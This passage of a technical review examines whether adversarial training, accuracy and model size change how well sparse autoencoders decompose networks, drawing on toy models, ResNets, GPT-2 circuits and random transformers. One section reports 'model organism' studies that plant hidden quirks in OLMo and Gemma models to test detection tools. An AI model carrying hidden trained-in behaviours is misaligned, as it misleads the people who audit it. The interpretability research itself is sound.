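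The limits are small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so an attack with ε = 3 that spreads its change evenly alters each value by about 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs because some patterns that predict the label are too faint to survive an attack. Suppose one pixel is slightly brighter in every photograph of one class. An ordinary classifier can identify that class without error from the pixel alone. If the attacker's limit is larger than the difference in brightness, the attacker can erase the difference in every training image, and the network learns to ignore the pixel, even though it would have helped on ordinary photographs. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, classifies 69.8 percent of ImageNet test photographs correctly after ordinary training and 53.1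 percent after adversarial training with ε = 3.

But adversarially trained networks can be better at other tasks. Salman and colleagues froze their networks and trained linear probes on them to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The probe on an ordinary ResNet-18 was 75.0 percent accurate. The probe on a ResNet-18 trained against attacks that could shift every pixel value by up to 4 levels was 90.6 percent accurate, although that network's ImageNet accuracy was only 52.5 percent. If adversarial training also makes networks easier to decompose, decomposability will rise with CIFAR-10 probe accuracy but fall as ImageNet accuracy rises.

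### Why overlapping features help an attacker

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. If they are right, reducing superposition can make a network more robust and should also make its representations easier for an SAE to decompose.

Their argument starts from interference, the leakage between features whose directions overlap. If an attacker changes the strength of each feature i by δ_i, the reading of feature t changes by

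Σ_i ⟨w_t, w_i⟩ δ_i

where w_i is the direction of feature i. For a total change of length ρ, the attacker does best by making each δ_i proportional to the overlap ⟨w_t, w_i⟩. The reading then moves by ρ times the square root of the summed squared overlaps.

If 100 features have directions of length one, spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is only about 0.2. But the squared overlaps for each feature, including its overlap with itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker who changes the feature activations by a vector of length ρ can therefore move any feature's reading by up to √5 ρ, or about 2.2ρ. If the directions were all at right angles, the limit would be ρ. Ordinary inputs rarely cause this much interference because they activate few features.

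### Two interventions in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis tested the argument on a small network with 100 input features and 20 hidden units, a simplified version of the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity. The network compresses the features x into h = Wx and rebuilds them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error between x and x′.

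The advantage of the toy model is that its superposition is directly measurable. Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖²_F, approximately counts the represented features. Dividing by 20 gives features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. (The paper writes the divisor as n, its symbol for the 100 features. But dividing by 100 would give at most about 1, so the divisor must be the number of hidden units.)

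To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which the share of active features ranged from 100 percent down to 10 percent. Sparser data led to more superposition. They then attacked each network by changing its inputs by one-tenth of the average input's length. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features pair up in opposite directions. Varying sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should, if anything, make attacks harder, because fewer ReLU units are active.

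In the reverse intervention, Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference on average as the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would suggest, so the number of features isn't the only thing that affects robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of feature directions are less vulnerable than others.

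Attacks also exploit interference in trained image classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made vision transformers compress their final representation into a few numbers before choosing a class. The more the representation was compressed, the better the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

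Their results also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to overlap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, networks that used 20 numbers were 66.3 percent accurate, with an average overlap between class directions of 0.16. Networks that used 30 were 66.2 percent accurate, with an average overlap of 0.12. With 100 numbers, accuracy rose only to 70.2 percent, but the overlap fell to 0.06. These class directions are from the last layer and may not be the features an SAE would find.

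### Four ResNet-18s with known accuracy

Gorton and Lewis tested real networks, using ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained at four attack strengths. They trained SAEs on the outputs of each network's four stages, with eight times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and used SAE error as a stand-in for superposition. The main comparison used TopK SAEs with k set to 8, 16 and 32. At each k, more robust networks had lower error.

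Gorton and Lewis don't report the networks' accuracy, but Salman and colleagues do:

| Attack strength ε in training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rank of SAE error at equal k (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 1 |

Across these four networks, the less accurate a network is on ImageNet, the better SAEs reconstruct its representations. This order is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the attack strength was set in advance and the pattern recurs at three sparsities. But lower accuracy may not be the cause. Stronger attacks in training lower both accuracy and SAE error, and a network that lost 24 points of accuracy for some other reason, such as too little training, might not be any easier to decompose.

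Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations using its own mean and standard deviation, which rules out differences in overall scale and constant offsets as explanations. They didn't score the latents for interpretability, so the result covers only reconstruction.

The paper names ResNet-18 throughout but gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of the larger ResNet-50. ResNet-18's are 64, 128, 256 and 512. The repository the paper links to contains adversarially trained ResNet-18s. One of its files, hadisalman's *robust-imagenet-models / resnet18_l2_eps3.ckpt*, is 93.6 megabytes, too small for ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights at the usual four bytes each. The network was therefore probably ResNet-18, and the widths a mistake. The relation with accuracy would be the same either way, since ResNet-50's accuracy also falls, from 75.8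 to 56.1 percent, over the same four attack strengths.

Another experiment counted the latents that attacked images activate. In the last stage, ordinary photographs activated 126 latents on average, and photographs altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker, single-step attack barely changed the number. Gorton and Lewis expected the increase, because an attacker who exploits interference has to disturb many features at once. But an attack also produces activations unlike those of ordinary photographs, and an SAE may need more latents for any unfamiliar activation, whether or not it involves superposition.

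### Which features a robust network gives up

Adversarial training might reduce superposition by making the network represent fewer features. Elimadi tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), using the same toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units. When all features had the same range of strengths, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at each of four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90. Elimadi left out sparsities of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of network drop most features, and 0.98 and above, where both keep them all.

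In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsities. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

The match is so exact because the attacker's limit falls between the strengths of the two kinds of feature. At a sparsity of 0.90, an active robust feature has a strength of about 5.7 and an active non-robust one about 0.19. The attacker's limit is a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9, which is nearly five times the strength of a non-robust feature but only a sixth of the strength of a robust one. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any non-robust feature, so a network that represents one gives the attacker a way to cause errors. Dropping all 70 non-robust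 features barely affects performance on ordinary inputs, because together they make up about 0.3 percent of the average squared input.

The toy network loses most of its features but hardly any performance, whereas ResNet-18 loses 24 points of ImageNet accuracy. If ResNet-18 also drops fragile features, those features must matter a lot for classifying objects. That would explain why accuracy and SAE error fall together, since the network would have fewer features to represent and less evidence for its answers. But the toy network reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, and Elimadi notes that the result can be sensitive to the ratio between the two feature sizes. The toy network shows that dropping fragile features is a possible mechanism, but not that ImageNet networks use it.

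### When adversarial training adds features

In other networks, adversarial training increases the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how an SAE's activity spreads over its latents. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activation across all inputs, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

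Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70 percent of the activity and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. On toy networks whose superposition was known, this measure correlated with the true value at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues then adversarially trained networks of many sizes on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

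| Network and task | Change in effective features as attacks in training get stronger |
|---|---|
| Digits or clothing, 2 classes | Rise, up to double |
| Digits or clothing, 10 classes | Fall, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer of 8 units, digits | Fall, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, digits | Rise, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fall, by up to 50% |
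| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rise, up to fourfold |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of its width, deep layers | No rise |

The effect of adversarial training on the number of features a network represents appears to depend on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some. With three classes, however, training against mild attacks often increased the number of features and training against stronger ones reduced it. The relation with ResNet-18's width is based on only four widths.

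This account can explain the difference between the two ResNet-18 experiments. The last stage has 512 dimensions in both, but CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The ImageNet network is therefore probably short of capacity, and Bereska and colleagues would predict that it drops features. Salman and colleagues' accuracies fit the idea that robustness takes up capacity. Raising ε from 0 to 5 lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 19.7 points, but the drop is 16.0 points for a version twice as wide and 12.7 for one four times as wide. If spare capacity explains the difference, robust training should lower SAE error less in the wider networks and might even raise it.

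The experiments may not conflict, because the number of effective features depends on how many latents the whole dataset uses, while reconstruction error at a fixed k depends on whether k latents are enough for each image. For example, a layer with a separate feature for each of ten classes, one active at a time, has ten effective features, but an SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct it perfectly. A robust network could therefore have more effective features than an ordinary one and also a lower SAE error.

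The feature counts also depend on the SAE. Bereska and colleagues used the same L1 penalty for every network and list no rescaling of the activations among their settings. With a fixed penalty, larger activations alone would leave more latents active. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations because the activations differed somewhat between their networks. Bereska and colleagues advise against reading their counts as literal numbers of features.

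### Whether lower error means less superposition

Gorton and Lewis infer from the lower SAE error that robust training reduces superposition in ResNet-18. More superposition gives the SAE more features to represent, with more of them active at once, so it should raise the error. They couldn't think of another change in a network that would lower the error without reducing superposition, but at least one had appeared in print three years earlier.

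Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. For each layer, they found the directions along which the activations vary most and measured how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. The variance fell slightly faster in the robust networks, so their activations were concentrated in fewer directions. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found the same tendency in the language model GPT-2.

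Concentrating a layer's variance in fewer directions lowers SAE error even when the layer has no features that could overlap. For example, two 512-dimensional layers could contain only normally distributed noise, with the j-th largest variance along their principal directions proportional to j^−0.5 in one layer and j^−0.7 in the other. An SAE with k = 32 could represent the 32 directions with the most variance, using one latent for positive values and one for negative values of each. It would leave 77 percent of the variance unexplained in the first layer and 65 percent in the second. Standardising each neuron does not necessarily remove this difference.

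Superposition can increase even as activations become easier to reconstruct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay and no imposed bottleneck. The number of directions holding 95 percent of the variance in the final representation fell from 29 at the weakest setting to 6 at the strongest, where an SAE with k = 8 would need only 12 latents to capture that 95 percent. But with ten classes sharing about six dimensions, the class directions must overlap, and the attacks showed much stronger signs of interference than at the weakest setting.

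Gorton and Lewis anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone can explain it differently afterwards. That is fair, but it deserves less credit because the result was also predictable without superposition, from the finding that robust networks have more concentrated activations. Their toy experiments remain good evidence that robustness can reduce superposition. The ResNet-18 result is weaker evidence for that, though it still shows that the less accurate networks are easier to reconstruct.

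A control could test whether robust training lowers SAE error by concentrating variance or by changing the features. For each network, a researcher could generate random activations with the same variances and correlations as the real ones but no sparse features, and train a second SAE on them. If robust training lowered the error by the same amount on the random activations, concentrated variance would explain the result. A larger drop on the real activations would point to a change in the features.

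Salman and colleagues' networks would also allow comparisons at nearly equal accuracy. Their ResNet-50 with ε = 1 has an ImageNet accuracy of 70.4 percent, and their ordinary ResNet-18 has 69.8 percent, but these two differ in size as well as robustness. Their ResNet-18 with ε = 0.1 reaches 68.8 percent. If its SAE error were already clearly lower than the ordinary ResNet-18's, robust training would have changed decomposability with little change in accuracy.

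## Language models with matched task performance

Adversarial training reduced the ImageNet accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18s by up to a third, so it is unclear whether the training itself or the lower accuracy made their activations easier to reconstruct. Comparing models with equal accuracy would help separate the two effects. Elimadi made such a comparison with a language model, in the GPT-2 experiment that found more concentrated activations after adversarial training.

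### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

Both versions started from the same published copy of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard version simply learned to predict the next token. The robust version minimised

L = (1 − α)·L_clean + α·L_adv

where L_clean is the ordinary prediction loss and L_adv is the loss under attack. Nobody can alter a word slightly, as one can a pixel, so the attack changes the embedding, the vector that stands for each token before the first layer. In ten steps, it can move every embedding by up to a fraction ε of the average embedding's length. For the main robust version, α was 0.5 and ε was 0.1. After training, the attack raised the standard version's loss by 1.64 and the robust version's by 0.36.

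The matched task was indirect object identification (IOI), which tests whether a model can identify who receives something. After "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". An answer is correct if the model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one. Elimadi first tried to train both versions from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the standard one was right only 55.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Elimadi solved this problem by starting from a model that could already do the task.

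On 1,000 prompts, the standard version was 99.6 percent accurate and the robust version 99.4 percent, a difference of two prompts. Scores this near to 100 percent can still hide other differences, because a prompt counts as correct whether the right name wins by a narrow or a wide margin.

### How much easier the robust version is to decompose

Elimadi trained three SAEs, with different seeds, on each version's activations two-thirds of the way through the model. Each SAE had 12,288 latents and used an average of 32 per token.

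| Measure | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on IOI | 99.6% | 99.4% | −0.2 points |
| Squared error of the SAE (mean of three seeds) | 1.160 | 1.129 | −2.7% |
| Normalised loss of the SAE (one seed) | 0.0877 | 0.0768 | −12% |
| Latents active on IOI prompts (one seed) | 1,612 | 1,196 | −26% |
| Latents needed for 90% of the effect on the answer (one seed) | 343 | 276 | −20% |

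The robust version does better on all four SAE measures, and random variation between SAEs does not explain any of the gaps. The squared errors ranged from 1.158 to 1.162 for the standard version and from 1.128 to 1.130 for the robust one. The counts of active latents were just as consistent.

Still, a 2.7 percent difference in squared error is small. Elimadi repeated the experiment, training both the models and the SAEs on FineWeb, another collection of web text. The standard version's error was 5.5 percent lower than on the first collection, and the robust version's error was only 1.1 percent below the standard version's. Elimadi also used only one standard model for each collection, so the ordinary variation between standard models is unknown.

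The gap in normalised loss is larger than the gap in raw squared error because the SAE rescales every activation vector to the same length before reconstructing it. Raw squared error gives long vectors more weight, and the robust version's vectors have roughly 11 percent more squared length, which hides much of its advantage. After rescaling, the squared error is about 8.8 percent of the squared length for the standard version and 7.7 percent for the robust one, a real improvement, though the SAE reconstructs both well.

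The count of active latents includes every latent that activates on any of the three names or the last word, in any of the prompts or in copies with the names swapped. Both SAEs average 32 active latents per token on ordinary text, so the lower count probably means that the robust version's SAE reuses the same latents across more prompts. A person would have fewer latents to read, but the comparison didn't include interpretability scores, so it doesn't show whether each one would be easier to understand.

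Elimadi trained five other robust versions with weaker attacks or a smaller α. All seven models were between 99.4 and 99.6 percent accurate on IOI, and all six robust ones had lower squared error than the standard one, by 0.8 to 2.5 percent. But the more robust models among the six didn't reliably have lower error. The rank correlation between vulnerability to the attack and squared error was only 0.2. The average number of latents active on IOI fell much more steadily with robustness, from 1,601 in the standard model to 1,182 in the most robust one.

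### A check that needs no SAE

The gaps could come from the way SAEs train, not from the activations. To check, Elimadi measured α-ReQ, which describes how fast the variance of the activations falls from one direction to the next. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th largest direction, the measure is the exponent a in

λ_i ∝ i^(−a)

The fit leaves out the five directions with the most variance, which dominate the rest, and the 10 percent with the least, which are close to numerical noise. At the layer with the SAEs, the exponent was 0.807 for the standard version and 0.838 for the robust one. With these exponents, the hundredth direction has 15.6 percent as much variance as the tenth in the standard version and 14.5 percent in the robust version. The exponent rose with robustness across all seven models.

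This shows that the trend doesn't come only from a quirk of SAE training. It doesn't show that the robust model has fewer features or that they overlap less, because concentrated variance also lowers SAE error, as it may have done in the ResNets. For pure noise in 768 dimensions with these two exponents, an SAE that keeps the 32 largest directions would have about 4 percent lower error with the steeper law. By this rough calculation, concentrated variance alone could explain the gap in raw squared error, though probably not all of the 12 percent gap in normalised loss.

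### Whether a smaller circuit comes with it

An SAE decomposes the activations of one layer, but explaining how the model chooses between "Anna" and "Tom" requires knowing which parts of the model produce that choice. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own. If the robust version's computation is simpler, its circuit for IOI should be smaller.

Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 156 nodes. Of these, 144 are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 are MLPs, which process each token's vector separately. An edge carries the output of one node to a later one, and there are 32,491 edges. Each prompt has a corrupted copy with the two names swapped. An attribution method called EAP-IG estimates how much the answer depends on each edge, by comparing what the edge carries in the two copies. The k edges with the largest estimates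 keep their normal values, and all the others get their values from the corrupted copy. The faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupted))

where Y is the average margin by which the score of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one. If the margin is 4 on the clean prompts and −4 on the corrupted ones, a circuit with a margin of 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 85 percent.

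Elimadi measured faithfulness on 200 prompts at 16 circuit sizes, and recorded the first size that reached each target.

| Faithfulness reached | Edges, standard | Edges, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version's circuit is larger than the standard version's, the same size or much smaller, depending on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85 percent faithfulness as a circuit, because it doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough. At or above that threshold, the robust version's circuit never has more edges than the standard version's, and at high faithfulness it has far fewer.

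But the ratios exaggerate the difference between the two curves. With 1,000 edges, the standard version reaches 87 percent faithfulness and the robust version 91 percent. The standard version then improves very slowly, to 89 percent with 2,000 edges and 90 percent with 4,000, so a gap of a few points in faithfulness becomes a fourfold gap in edges. The eightfold gap at 95 percent is even less reliable, because the robust version reaches 97 percent with 2,000 edges but falls back to 92 percent with 4,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95 percent at all larger sizes, the gap would be twofold, with 16,000 edges for the standard version and 8,000 for the robust one.

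The standard version's circuit has 16,000 edges, half of those in the whole model, which is too many for a person to study. Some of the extra edges may be there only because of how the method ranks edges. A better search might find a smaller circuit in either version, so each count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

At 90 and 95 percent, it is more certain that the robust models need fewer edges than how many fewer they need. All four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90 percent and 2,000 for 95 percent. With FineWeb, the robust version again needed fewer edges than the standard one, 1,000 against 4,000 for 90 percent and 2,000 against 8,000 for 95 percent. The main weakness is that all four robust models are compared with the same standard model, on one fixed set of prompts. Even the two standard models, one for each text collection,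 differ by a factor of two in the edges they need for 95 percent.

### Easy decomposition and simple computation

At 85 percent faithfulness, SAE error would have been a poor guide to the circuits, although people often treat a low error as a sign that a model's computation is simple. The seven models had between 1,182 and 1,601 latents active on IOI, but six of them needed 1,000 edges, and the seventh, a robust model, needed 2,000. The coarse grid could hide smaller differences, since a model that needs 600 edges and one that needs 950 both get a count of 1,000.

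SAE error and circuit size can diverge because the SAE has to reconstruct everything in one layer, on all kinds of text, while the circuit covers one behaviour across all layers. A layer can be easy to reconstruct from a few latents even if dozens of heads contributed to it, and a few heads could produce the whole behaviour in a model whose layers also hold thousands of unrelated features. The robust model did have smaller circuits at high faithfulness, so the two measures may still be related, but SAE error can't replace a direct search for the circuit.

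A circuit's size also depends on the units it is built from. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for the language model Gemma-2-2B had an average of 226 parts when built from SAE latents and 2,242 when built from neurons. The latent circuits were about ten times smaller, but they were no more necessary for the tasks, or specific to them, than the neuron circuits.

Researchers can also train models directly for small circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares ordinary transformers with transformers that have very few non-zero weights, at similar loss on text prediction. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models, so two models that predict text about equally well can differ greatly in how many connections a person has to trace. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable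 yet unfaithful*, mostly replicates the finding of smaller circuits. But in its tests, setting the discarded parts to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, so the counts depend on the method here too. The title also suggests that the circuits may not reflect what the full model does.

### Greater-Than, where the match fails

Elimadi ran the same analysis on a second task, Greater-Than, in which the model should complete a text such as "The siege lasted from 1741 to 17" with a number above 41. The score is the total probability of the larger two-digit years minus the total probability of the rest, so it runs from −1 to 1.

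The standard version scored 0.671 and the robust version 0.442, about a third lower. The robust version had 360 latents active on the task, compared with 563 for the standard version, and needed 2,000 edges for 95 percent faithfulness, compared with 8,000. These gaps look like the ones on IOI, but this isn't a matched test because the robust version does the task less well. It may use fewer latents and edges because it does less of the computation the task requires.

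The lost performance also affects how to read the IOI result. The models match on one easy task, but the SAEs were trained on general web text, so their error depends on everything the models represent. IOI accuracy hardly varies across the seven models, so it can't predict differences between their SAEs. The Greater-Than score has a Pearson correlation of 0.995 with the number of latents active on IOI. Stronger adversarial training lowers both, so the correlation doesn't mean that skill at comparing years requires more latents for names. Whether the models are matched depends on the task, much as adversarially trained ResNets were worse than ordinary ones on ImageNet and better on CIFAR-10.

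A stricter version of the experiment would also match the models on ordinary text prediction. Adversarial training might remove features that a model needs for tasks like Greater-Than, as it removed fragile features from the toy networks. In that case, some of the gain in decomposability would come from losing those features.

### The same behaviour from different training

Another way to match language models is to teach them the same behaviour by several methods. Researchers test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk, and check whether the tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how the model was taught the quirk.

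Szablewski and colleagues used three harmless quirks. One set of models states eight false facts about baking cakes, another favors Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third brings up submarines when discussing military subjects. For each quirk they trained seven versions of OLMo2-1B, a small language model whose training data are public. Two versions were trained on example conversations that show the quirk, and two on invented documents, such as news articles, that contain it indirectly. Two more were trained on pairs of answers with the quirky answer marked as better, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In each pair of versions, one was trained only on quirk data and the other also on an equal amount of unrelated data. For the last version, they reran the DPO stage of OLMo's own training with some of the data changed to fit the quirk. They consider this integrated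 version the most realistic, because a quirk that arises by accident would come from the ordinary training data. They repeated the set with Gemma, a model from Google, for a total of 61 models including variations.

To match the versions, the researchers adjusted the training until the quirk appeared at similar rates on 435 prompts meant to bring it out, as judged by a language model. Nearly all ended up within six points of the integrated version. The quirk almost never appeared on unrelated prompts, and a language model that read ordinary outputs could rarely guess it. The exceptions were the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, which the main results leave out.

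The table lists logit lens results for the other five OLMo submarine models. The logit lens translates an activation vector directly into word probabilities, as if the vector had already reached the model's output. The researchers applied it to the difference between the trained and original models' activations, and added up the probabilities of the submarine-related words among the top 100.

| Training method | Mentions submarines on military prompts | Logit lens, second-to-last layer | Logit lens, last layer |
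|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the quirk is 20 times easier to see in the model trained only on conversations than in the integrated model, although the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the conversation-only model has the lowest score of the five. The smallest numbers may be noise, but the choice of layer clearly changes which training method appears to make the quirk easiest to see.

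Other tools also separated models with matched behaviour. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 new models on outputs from the original ones, with Gemma learning from OLMo and OLMo from Gemma. These students showed quirky behaviour at matched rates, but the oracle's success on them fell to 16.3 percent, and to 5.6 percent when the teacher had been trained with DPO. This may be because the original training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations that the students don't inherit.

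Mixing in unrelated data, which many people expect to hide a quirk, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of the training data mattered little, at least for the cake models.

SAEs contributed almost nothing to these findings. Szablewski and colleagues tested them on 12 Gemma models, using an existing SAE for the original Gemma with 16,384 latents. They ran 50 prompts unrelated to the quirk and ranked latents by how much more they activated in the trained model than in the original. A language model then judged whether the published descriptions of the top latents were related to the quirk. The researchers compared the scores with a noise floor, the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to scores for the wrong quirk. Only one of the 12 models exceeded it, scoring 0.062 against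 a floor of 0.057, and about one would do so by chance. On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded the floor, but an investigator would have to know the topic already to choose those prompts.

The SAE results therefore can't rank the training methods, and the researchers left them out of their main comparison. The SAE was also trained on a model without the quirk, so it may lack a suitable latent. The experiment is good evidence that models with the same behaviour can differ greatly in what their activations reveal, but it is not evidence about decomposability, because nobody trained a new SAE on each model and compared how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

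### Larger models and larger dictionaries

These comparisons all keep model size fixed, but language models with better task performance are usually bigger. In 2024, Gao and colleagues studied the effect of size in a series of models that shared GPT-4's design. With 32 active latents per token, SAEs on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly in the larger models.

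In their fit for GPT-4, at 32 active latents, the part of the error that more latents can remove shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.16), where n is the number of latents. Halving that part would take about 70 times as many latents. According to the same fit, a normalised error of about 0.2 would remain however large the SAE became.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2 percent, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Loss recovered uses zeroing the layer as its baseline, and this harms a large language model so much that almost any SAE scores well by comparison.

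More recent work shows a similar pattern for reconstruction. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on three sizes of the language model Qwen3, at comparable layers near the middle of each model. Explained variance was 0.796 for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 0.743 for the one with 8 billion, so the larger model's SAE left about a quarter more variance unexplained.

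This was a side check with one training run per setting, and other choices matter about as much as model size. On Llama-3.1 8B, SAEs of the same size explained 0.716 of the variance on Python code and 0.667 on mathematical text. Larger SAEs explained more variance, but with diminishing returns, and going from 32,000 to 128,000 latents on Llama added only 3.9 points. If Qwen3 behaves similarly, the 8-billion-weight version would need more than four times as many latents to match the smaller one.

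One apparent counterexample is weak. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), the SAE on the largest of three language models had the lowest error. But the three SAEs came from different layers and differed about a hundredfold in how often their latents were active. The paper attributes the pattern to sparsity.

The layer also affects how much a larger SAE helps. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) analysed 844 published SAEs covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. Adding latents reduced error at different rates in different layers of the same model, and the best single predictor of the rate was how curved the set of activations is at each layer. Curvature is a problem for SAEs because they build activations out of straight directions. If a model represents the days of the week as points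 around a circle, an SAE with a few latents can only approximate the circle with flat pieces.

To separate the causes, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial curved surfaces. A surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs gained latents. Its curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest SAE size, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The team fitted the two Gemma models separately, so the result explains differences between layers, not the effect of model size. But Gao and colleagues used only one layer of each model, so some of the difference between their models could come from the curvature of the activations at that layer.

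An SAE can have higher reconstruction error on a larger model without having worse latents. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares three sizes of the image model DINOv3. SAEs on the larger models had higher error at a given sparsity, but their latents covered more known visual concepts and responded to each one more cleanly. The errors were not normalised, and the SAEs on larger models took more computation to train. All three models were also trained to imitate the same larger network, so they may represent the same concepts. The larger versions would then have more dimensions in which to keep those concepts apart.

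## Trained and randomly initialised transformers

Nearly every model compared so far could do its task reasonably well. A transformer with random weights can't do any task, and it predicts the next token about as well as a random pick from the vocabulary would. Yet on several common measures, SAEs score about as well on such a network as on a trained one. They would score much worse on it if accuracy determined how well an SAE can decompose a network.

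### Trained SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (an earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model.

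| Version | Token embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training began | Random, as before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
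| Control | New random noise every time a token occurs | Trained |

In every version except the control, a token always gets the same embedding, even if that embedding is random. In the control, the word "cat" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the network receives no usable information about the text.

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judging language model ranks a real activation above a false one, so 0.5 is chance.

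The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained one than to the control, and for Pythia-6.9B the trained and random curves overlapped across the layers. Explained variance showed broadly the same pattern. Changing the number of latents, the sparsity or the amount of training data gave similar results.

In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The step-0 version resembled the trained model less than the re-randomised versions did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising keeps the weights at their trained scale, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

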